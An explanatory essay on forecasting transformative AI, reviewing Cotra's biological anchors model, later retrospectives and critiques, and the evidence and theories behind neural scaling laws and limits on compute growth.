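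A neural network that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 has about 10¹¹. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how much data such a network would need. The estimate depended on the *horizon length*, her term for roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That might be one second for a slot machine and ten years for starting a company. Training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP with a horizon of one second, and a thousand times as much with a horizon a thousand times longer.

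She also considered three alternatives to this calculation. The first counts all the computation in a person's brain from birth to age 32. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds in 32 years gives 10²⁴ FLOP, which is not much more than GPT-3 used, so Cotra raised the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The second counts all the computation that animals did during evolution, assuming each did about as much as a nematode worm. About 10²⁰ animals, each doing 10⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, make 10⁴¹ FLOP. The third assumes a long horizon and a model that needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

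The medians in this table come from a summary by Epoch AI:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15–20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
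| All the anchors are much too low | Higher | 10% |

Two of the weights are ranges because Epoch gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, while Alexander's review gives 20% and 15%.

Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for this. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

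In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a model that needed 10³³ would have cost $10 quadrillion, many times the world's annual income. By 2040 the price of compute would have halved eight times. If the compute needed also halved every 2.5 years, the total cost would have fallen by a factor of 2¹⁶ to about $150 billion. Spending would have reached about $180 billion, just enough for a developer to train the model. Cotra puts about two-thirds of her weight on larger requirements, so her overall median for transformative AI is later, at 2052. Her model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and about 78% by 2100.

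Cotra thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She thought its long-term probabilities were too low, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Growth since 2020

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander asked why the report's median now looked about twenty years too late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates assumed in earlier forecasts with those Epoch had measured. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, with a factor of 3.6 from physical compute and 3 from more efficient algorithms. According to Alexander, Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of only 3.6 a year, including about 1.3 from algorithms, which implies about 2.8 from physical compute. Her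 assumptions about spending and chip prices were close, but she had left out the tendency of training runs to get longer.

The estimate of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. Cotra had relied mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, which tracked the compute needed to match an image classifier from 2012. She then assumed a slower rate than the study had found, for reasons that seemed sensible. Many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, which they couldn't do for the compute needed by a model that didn't exist yet, and a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that this part was weak, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

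Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching the 2012 classifier was easy. In chess, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who assisted Cotra, estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But he thought software mattered far more for playing at the 2015 level, because old programs can't make good use of modern amounts of compute. A single figure for algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance used to measure it.

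GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If effective compute had grown at a constant rate since then, it would reach the median of each anchor after this many years:

| Median requirement (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude from GPT-3 | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 10³² (short horizon) | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 10³³ (genome) | 10 | 18 | 10 |
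| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| 10³⁷ (long horizon) | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 18 | 32 | 17 |

Alexander puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the assumed growth rate and 12 at the observed one. An error in the growth rate affects every year of the wait, while a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about five years at the assumed rate and three at the observed one.

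Correcting only the algorithmic figure would cut the 22-year wait to 13 years, while correcting only physical compute would cut it to 18. The wait would also have been about 18 years if Cotra had used the ImageNet study's rate of about 1.7 times a year without slowing it. So slowing the rate accounts for roughly half of the error from algorithms, and the choice of study accounts for the rest.

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, but Cotra's median was 2052, partly because her growth rate slows down. After 2025, her assumptions about prices, algorithms and spending together give a growth factor of only about 2.5 a year, and spending eventually reaches its limit. At a factor of 2.5 a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years.

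The table also provides a small test of the anchors. At the observed rate, effective compute passed the median for the human lifetime anchor around 2025, and nothing like a second Industrial Revolution followed. Someone using the model today should move most of that anchor's 5% weight to the higher anchors.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't speed up its own development. Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report on how fast AI might go from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. He kept the assumption that AI's abilities rise continuously with training compute. The effective compute of the largest model determines what share of tasks AI can do. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms, so automating them adds to the research effort. More research makes compute cheaper and algorithms better, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more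 tasks.

The model is *semi-endogenous*, which means that progress comes from research inside the model but gets harder over time, so steady progress requires a growing research effort. It also requires an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy. Without any help from AI, that increase would take about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, and about four years if it grew 10.7 times a year.

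Alexander says the addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox then reran the model with newer figures, which moved the date to about 2030. Epoch's growth rates account for only part of this second change, although Alexander attributes it to them. According to Crox, the original model put full automation of the economy in 2040, and the new growth rates alone moved this to late 2034.

Crox also cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admitted that this share was hard to establish from data. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then worked out aggressive (2026), central (2027–28) and conservative (2035) scenarios, and the figure of 2030 is their mean. The rerun isn't clean evidence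 that the old model gives a good date once it has the right growth rates, because the change based on measurements moved the date less than the change based on a judgment about how close AI already was.

### Whether anyone can know the requirement

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the computing power of the brain to time AI before Cotra did. In 1988 he estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to when he had projected, but human-level AI didn't arrive. He was wrong to assume that a computer as powerful as the brain was enough.

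Cotra's approach corrects an obvious omission in Moravec's by counting the compute needed to train a model as well as to run it. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the larger problem. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and that people can graph only the first. He thinks the brain shows how much compute evolution needed, but that evolution works so differently from engineers that this figure is nearly useless for predicting how much they will need. He compares using it to predicting that AGI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts.

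Holden Karnofsky replied that he *would* take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved with the power it used, if that power were only now approaching the brain's, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at around insect-like levels of power. He thought computation met conditions like these. This answers the comparison with watts well, because it gives reasons to think compute matters. It is weaker on how much compute is needed, since performance can improve steadily with compute without our knowing how much is enough.

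Karnofsky defended the report more modestly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms of it but still found it useful for setting bounds. Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy argue similarly in his dialogue that the report gives at least a soft upper limit on the compute AGI needs. He replies that this is true only if a scaled-up network would work at all, which he doubts.

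The imaginary Open Philanthropy then points out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's argument. If the design might not work, AGI could take much longer than the report's median, so he can't also say that the median is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes this and falls back on two separate claims, that the method provides almost no information about dates and that his own view of AI leads him to expect AGI sooner.

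### Whether a new paradigm would change the answer

Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress as a steady halving of the compute needed. By his calculation, her assumptions implied that 2006 methods could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra compute wouldn't have solved that.

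Xu's idea that each algorithm has a limited useful range answers part of this objection. In his model, old and new algorithms perform about equally well at small scales, and the new ones mainly let performance keep rising as compute grows. This saves the general approach, but it also means that a measurement taken at an old level of performance understates how much algorithms matter at the frontier. Cotra's estimate went wrong in this way. Yudkowsky's example was a warning about this parameter four years before the retrospective, though he drew a different lesson from it.

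Yudkowsky concluded that researchers would replace the current approach altogether. They look for ways to reach their goals with fewer resources, so he thought that AGI in 2040 would probably come from a method nobody had foreseen in 2021. He expected new methods to reduce the compute AGI needs because knowledge mostly accumulates, although a new method might need more, as deep learning did compared with the programs of Moravec's day. Karnofsky thought a new approach was possible but saw no reason to be confident that one would dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade.

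By February 2026, Alexander judged that no such replacement had happened. He counted one important change since Cotra's report, around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute while answering a question. This sped up progress on long tasks, but he considered it too small to explain the report's error. A critic of the retrospective answers that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress continued. Others reply that computing at answer time soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

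They are partly arguing about what counts as a new paradigm, which doesn't affect the date. But if computing at answer time lowers the training compute that AGI requires, then in a model like Cotra's, R falls and the date moves earlier.

Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 whether or not something replaced deep learning. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or it would be slow enough for researchers to find something better first. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up well, even though deep learning turned out to be the faster route.

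### One parameter hidden among many

Most early criticism of Cotra's report was about its use of nematodes and the genome. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's forecast essentially followed from the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If it continues long enough, there will be enough compute for any of the anchors, however strange. Nostalgebraist also mentioned briefly that the algorithmic forecast was based on a single paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

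Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers. His own 2022 review shows how easy this is to miss. To test the assumptions, he changed several together: he reweighted the anchors, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, made algorithms improve faster and made the price of compute fall more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But the faster algorithms made AGI arrive earlier, while the lower spending limit and the slower fall in compute prices delayed it, so the changes partly canceled out. He would probably have found the number that mattered if he had changed them one at a time.

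Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, said Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a distribution for the compute requirement but fixed values for important rates, such as the growth in algorithmic efficiency. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

Assuming a fixed growth rate for effective compute can change a forecast substantially. Suppose AGI requires twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than we have now, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it grows by 5.6 orders of magnitude in ten years, and the chance of AGI within that time is 1.6%. At 10.7 times a year, the chance is 28%. A forecaster who gives the slower rate 90% and the faster one 10% should put the chance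 at 4.3%, nearly three times the figure for the slower rate alone. With even odds between the two rates, the chance is 15%. Small doubts about the growth rate therefore mostly affect the chance of early arrival, which Cotra's model put at about 8% before 2030.

One could also suspect that Cotra adjusted the parameters, perhaps without meaning to, until the answer seemed respectable. Yudkowsky cites *Platt's law*, the observation that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. But when the forecaster Matthew Barnett ran a regression on past forecasts, they didn't fit the law well unless he dropped every date after 2100, and even then the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Cotra also had little freedom over the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter most, because she knew of only one other study that had tried to measure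 it systematically, mostly on problems outside machine learning. She did choose to slow the rate, though, and her other errors also tended to make the date later.

Errors in the same direction distort an estimate much more than independent ones. If an estimate is the product of five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. If all five errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 32.

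### Averaging anchors nobody believes

The critic of Alexander's retrospective also objects to combining the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods give noisy estimates of the same quantity, because their errors tend to cancel. Cotra's anchors are instead rival accounts of what AGI requires, and hardly anyone thinks the computation done by ancient worms determines that. The critic compares the report to an economic forecast that gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. Even though including these scenarios might not change the average growth rate, a reader would wonder how the economist had arrived at the other 80%.

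Alexander's defense is that the estimates hardly change if you drop the extreme anchors and keep only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This is a fair defense of the median but not of the rest of the distribution, because the lifetime and short-horizon anchors provide much of the early probability, and the evolution anchor provides much of the probability after 2100. Anyone who used the report for its 10% chance by 2031 was relying on the anchors that Alexander wants to set aside.

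When nobody knows which hypothesis is right, it is still reasonable to divide credence among the rivals, and the general formula requires it. But each weight should be the forecaster's actual credence in that hypothesis. Cotra gave 10% to the evolution anchor. The anchor's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP makes some sense as a rough ceiling, since engineers shouldn't need more computation than evolution's blind search did. It makes less sense to give 10% credence to that figure as the actual requirement, because by 2020 researchers had training methods far more efficient than evolution.

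### Correct premises and a wrong date

Alexander says that the report's premises held up but its date didn't. The first two premises did hold up, since developers kept increasing compute and performance kept improving with it. He also thinks the anchors match how far AI seems to have come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is an impression and not a measurement of what AGI requires. The other three premises will remain untested until AGI arrives or effective compute passes the higher anchors without it.

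Unlike Moravec's date, 2052 has also not yet been proved wrong. Alexander judges it against current forecasts, most of which are earlier, and those could be mistaken. But we know the assumed growth rate was wrong, because people have measured it. A forecaster can agree completely with Cotra that compute drives progress and that more of it is coming, and still be off by ten years because of one number. Agreeing with the direction of a trend is therefore a poor reason to trust a date derived from it.

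The observed rate can't last indefinitely either. Crox expected physical compute to grow at its recent pace only until around 2030, after which each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for its next model. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and then only doubles each year, it reaches the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2034, the long-horizon median of 10³⁷ in 2042 and the evolution median of 10⁴¹ in 2056. These dates span more than two decades, whereas they would fall within a few years of each other if the fast growth continued.

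## From training compute to prediction error

Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how much data a brain-sized network would need, and most scaling arguments rely on these laws somewhere. The laws bear on the premises that developers keep increasing the inputs to AI and that the relation between inputs and performance holds beyond the measured range. Performance here means *loss*, a model's average prediction error. A language model processes text as *tokens*, words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, because −ln(p) falls as p rises. The same logarithmic score can be used to grade human forecasters.

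### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a *power law*, which means that multiplying an input by some factor always divides the loss by the same amount. For training compute C, with C₀ a constant, they found:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

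Doubling compute lowers loss by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or about a million, times as much compute. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of flattening at the top. But under the formula, loss approaches zero as compute grows, which can't be right because text is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually.

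Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Developers can reduce only the last two terms. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so with a fixed compute budget, developers can train a larger model only by using less text.

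The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colors of the points in a graph, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. It had also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the researchers probably had fewer than 500. The corrected formula is:

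L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to two imaginary ones with 100 and 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
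| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 times the compute | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

If developers split their compute optimally between model size and data, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. The million-fold figure is for halving the *whole* loss under a formula with no irreducible part. Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss, because 1.817 of its 1.974 is irreducible.

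At the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute that Epoch measured, a 49-fold increase takes about three years. Each halving also removes less than the one before. Chinchilla's loss is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 13.9%. With 10,000 times the compute, this would rise to 15.8%, and the limit is 16.2%. Small differences in loss can still matter. By this formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on the MMLU knowledge test.

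### How well the formulas extrapolate

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times as large and train them on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. They thought the earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had planned every training run for the same number of tokens, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes follow-up work that also examined how the two groups counted parameters and concludes that the newer advice is robust.

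Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice by training Chinchilla. One of their three analyses had used compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Chinchilla took nearly 200 times as much. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. By the corrected formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. A smooth curve from 2020 had therefore led developers to waste a lot of compute, even though it correctly predicted that larger runs would reach lower losses.

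Forecasts of the loss are more fragile than the advice about size and data. The original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92, and the corrected ones give 1.97. With 10,000 times the compute, the forecasts are 1.75 and 1.85. The original forecast is then below 1.817, a loss no model can reach under the corrected constants. The two fits use the same formula and overlapping data, so a forecaster couldn't tell which to believe from the smoothness of the curve.

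*Skaling* (2026) tests how well scaling formulas extrapolate by fitting them to some training runs and predicting others. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 95% to over 99% of the variation in the runs used for fitting. In the four comparisons far outside the range of those runs, its errors were three to seven times as large as within that range. The paper's new formula did better in most tests, but on one large set of runs its error far outside the fitted range was still almost six times its error within it.

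The curve may also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature at their largest compute budgets, which was one reason they included bigger models than Kaplan and colleagues had. A slight bend makes little difference to a forecast for ten times the compute, but it could greatly change a forecast for a million times as much.

### Why loss might follow a power law

If we knew why loss follows these curves, we might be able to work out where it would stop following them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations for the case that matters most in practice, in which developers keep increasing both model size and data, and judged that researchers still understood the causes poorly.

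In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from the number of independent ways the data can vary, called its *intrinsic dimension*, d. They suppose that a network divides the space of inputs into small regions and approximates the right answer within each by a straight line or flat surface. A network with N parameters can make about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). The approximation error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss to the square of the error, so loss falls as N^(−4/d). When d is large, loss therefore falls slowly over a very wide range of network sizes.

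The prediction worked well when small networks learned to imitate other networks with a known number of inputs, but less well for language. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that loss falls *at least* as fast as N^(−4/d), but a bound this loose makes the theory a poor forecasting tool. Halving the loss requires a model about 9,000 times as large under the measured exponent, but about 6 million times as large under the exponent implied by a dimension of 90.

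Sharma and Kaplan expect the law to end when the model runs out of data or its error falls to the minimum set by the randomness in the text. They also suggest it could change if further progress required modeling finer variations that smaller networks ignore. Their theory predicts that the model size at which scaling ends will rise exponentially with d. They roughly confirmed this in toy experiments, but the prediction doesn't give a specific size for language models.

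Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this theory to cases where one input is fixed. If the amount of data is fixed while the network gets wider, loss approaches a plateau, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the width. If the network's size is fixed while the data grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the amount of data. They found these exponents of 1 in many kinds of networks and datasets. Away from the plateau, the exponent should again depend on the dimension of the data. Adding noise to images changed the exponent, while grouping the images into broader categories didn't, which fits the theory. The link to measured dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than on artificial ones.

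According to this theory, the power law in compute should end in a plateau if developers run out of text but keep building larger models. The theory doesn't predict when they will run out.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a very different explanation. It proposes that a model learns separate facts and skills, such as continuing a numbered list, in order of how often each helps to predict text. Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and loss falls as N^−α. Individual skills can appear suddenly while the average over thousands of them improves smoothly.

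Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed this pattern. Networks learned the tasks one after another, roughly in order of frequency, and total loss followed the predicted curve. To get a rough picture of the skills in a real language model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The difference is within the margin of error, but that margin was at least 0.2, and they used only the smallest model in the series.

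The theory's predictions about data are less accurate. It predicts a data exponent of α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for model size. Given Besiroglu and colleagues' size exponent of 0.348, it predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but they measured 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. Michaud and colleagues themselves consider it risky to assume that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

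If the theory is roughly right, the law would break where the frequencies of the remaining skills stop following the pattern, but nobody has a list of those skills. The theory also implies that a skill half as common in the training text takes twice as much text to learn. Average loss could therefore fall smoothly for a long time without a model learning a particular rare skill.

Newer work disagrees about whether the data explain scaling laws. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained models to predict random walks on networks of points and found power laws even when the data had no power-law pattern. A scaling law therefore doesn't require frequencies like those in Michaud and colleagues' theory, though they may be sufficient. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the exponents changed steadily as they made language simpler. *Neural Scaling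 Universality* (2026) instead proposes that general features of training fix the exponents, and that changing the data or the network's design changes only the constant multipliers.

This disagreement matters for forecasts because better data and designs would save a fixed fraction of compute if they change only the constants, but would become more valuable as models grow if they change the exponents.

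*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the most precise prediction so far. It argues that more text lets a model detect connections between words that are further apart. The predicted exponent for data is γ/(2β), where γ measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model reads more of the preceding text, and β measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the results of training two kinds of language model on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, the models were small, and the theory covers only the case in which performance is limited by the amount of data. It also assumes that a model learns short-range patterns quickly, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to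 be false for some designs.

None of these theories gives an amount of compute at which the largest language models should stop following the curve. For now, the best reason to extend it another factor of ten is that it has already held for many. That is decent evidence for the next factor of ten, but weaker evidence for each one after that.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formulas for loss don't cover this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPU-hours) to look for an equivalent. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, R, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

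R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. Unlike a power law, this formula has an upper limit. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. This is encouraging, but it only doubles the compute, whereas AGI forecasts usually extend the curve by a factor of thousands. The ceiling also changes with the method and the size of the model. Using more precise numbers in one step of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better at small budgets had lower ceilings. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that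 a much larger model in the same experiments matched the standard one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The formula can therefore predict when one run will stop improving, but it can't show that reinforcement learning in general will stop improving.

Reinforcement-learning compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. Khatri and colleagues cite R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Starting from DeepSeek's ratio, a first tenfold increase adds about a third to total training compute, and a second multiplies the total by about 3.5. After that, reinforcement learning accounts for most of the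 compute and can grow only about as fast as the total.

Reinforcement learning also provides little information for its cost. A model in these experiments could write up to about 14,000 tokens in one attempt, and the reward for a right or wrong answer contains at most one bit of information, whereas in pre-training a model gets feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning can still be worth the money because it rewards solving the problem instead of imitating text, but we have no reason to expect a dollar spent on it to buy the same progress as a dollar spent on pre-training.

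A model's performance can also depend on how long it reasons when it answers, which takes compute beyond that used in training. One simple version is to let the model try repeatedly and keep any answer that passes a check. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 230 give a 90% chance. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Without a reliable check, the user has to find the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

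Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over every use, but longer reasoning costs money each time. A system that needs 230 attempts might therefore meet Kokotajlo's definition of AGI but be too expensive to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's. Forecasters who use a trend in performance need to know whether the cost of each answer rose too.

### Money, chips, power and text

Scaling arguments assume that inputs will keep growing as well as that the curve will keep its shape, and money is the first limit on that growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. The rest of the 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, a factor of 2.8, has to come from larger budgets and longer runs. If larger budgets supplied all of that factor, a run that costs $1 billion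 today would cost $59 billion in four years and $3.5 trillion in eight.

This kind of arithmetic is why Crox expected growth to slow around 2030. If spending then stopped rising and only the 30% annual gain from hardware remained, a 49-fold increase in compute would take 15 years instead of three. Forecasters who extend the present rate to 2040 are therefore assuming either enormous budgets or much faster hardware progress.

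The supply of chips and electricity also limits how fast training compute can grow. Suppose that chips double in both speed and energy efficiency every two years. For compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, a training run of fixed length would still need about 2.5 times as many chips and 2.5 times as much power each year. If one run draws 100 megawatts, a run four years later would draw more than 4 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Building that capacity takes time even for a company that can afford it. Longer runs would need fewer chips and less power, but runs can't keep getting longer if developers want to release a new model every year or so.

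Text becomes a limit because model size and data have to grow together. When compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the best amount of text nearly doubles each year. If developers had only 14 trillion tokens of suitable text, then starting from the third row of the earlier table, they could still use 100 times the compute by making the model 100 times as large. The reducible loss would fall from 0.069 to 0.040, but a developer with enough text could achieve the same reduction with only 22 times the compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on those 14 trillion tokens would have a reducible loss of 0.032, all of it due to the shortage of data.

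This assumes that developers use each token once and that all tokens are equally useful. But developers can reuse text, pay experts to write more, or train on text that other models produced. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which models trained on better data needed fewer tokens per parameter. These are good reasons not to treat the amount of text on the internet as a hard limit on AI progress. However, a model trained on different data is no longer on the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, so the constants from that curve are little help in predicting its loss.

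### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress, which Cotra underestimated, is hard to measure even in retrospect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates with similar figures, one of which measures something different. Epoch estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Amodei guesses about fourfold a year. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues gives about threefold, but for the cost of *running* a model of a given quality. That cost can fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, so the study isn't evidence about the cost of training the best model.

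The post's alternative figures are rough guesses by someone who admits to having no experience in training language models. Its analysis of what the estimates measure is still useful, because it shows how one invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−0.10 with an old method and as C^−0.15 with a new one, and that the two perform equally well at today's compute. If developers use 100 times today's compute with the new method, the old one would need 1,000 times today's compute to match it, so the new method saves a factor of ten in compute. At 10,000 times today's compute, it saves a factor of 100. Researchers who measured the saving at each stage would report rapid progress, even though nobody had improved the algorithm between measurements.

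The post argues, based on analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, that most of Epoch's figure comes from two changes of this kind. One was the switch to the *Transformer*, the network design that nearly all language models now use, and the other was the better balance between size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The author guesses that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

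If that is right, some of the measured algorithmic progress happens because compute grows, and it is a mistake to multiply the two as if they were independent. A slowdown in spending would reduce both. With algorithmic progress of only 30% a year, Alexander's estimate of the wait from GPT-3 to AGI rises from 12 years to 18.

Another problem is deciding which improvements count as algorithmic. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, they could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but anyone who also counts all the new chips as growth in compute would be counting the same gain twice. According to the post, Amodei's fourfold figure may well include some gains of this kind.

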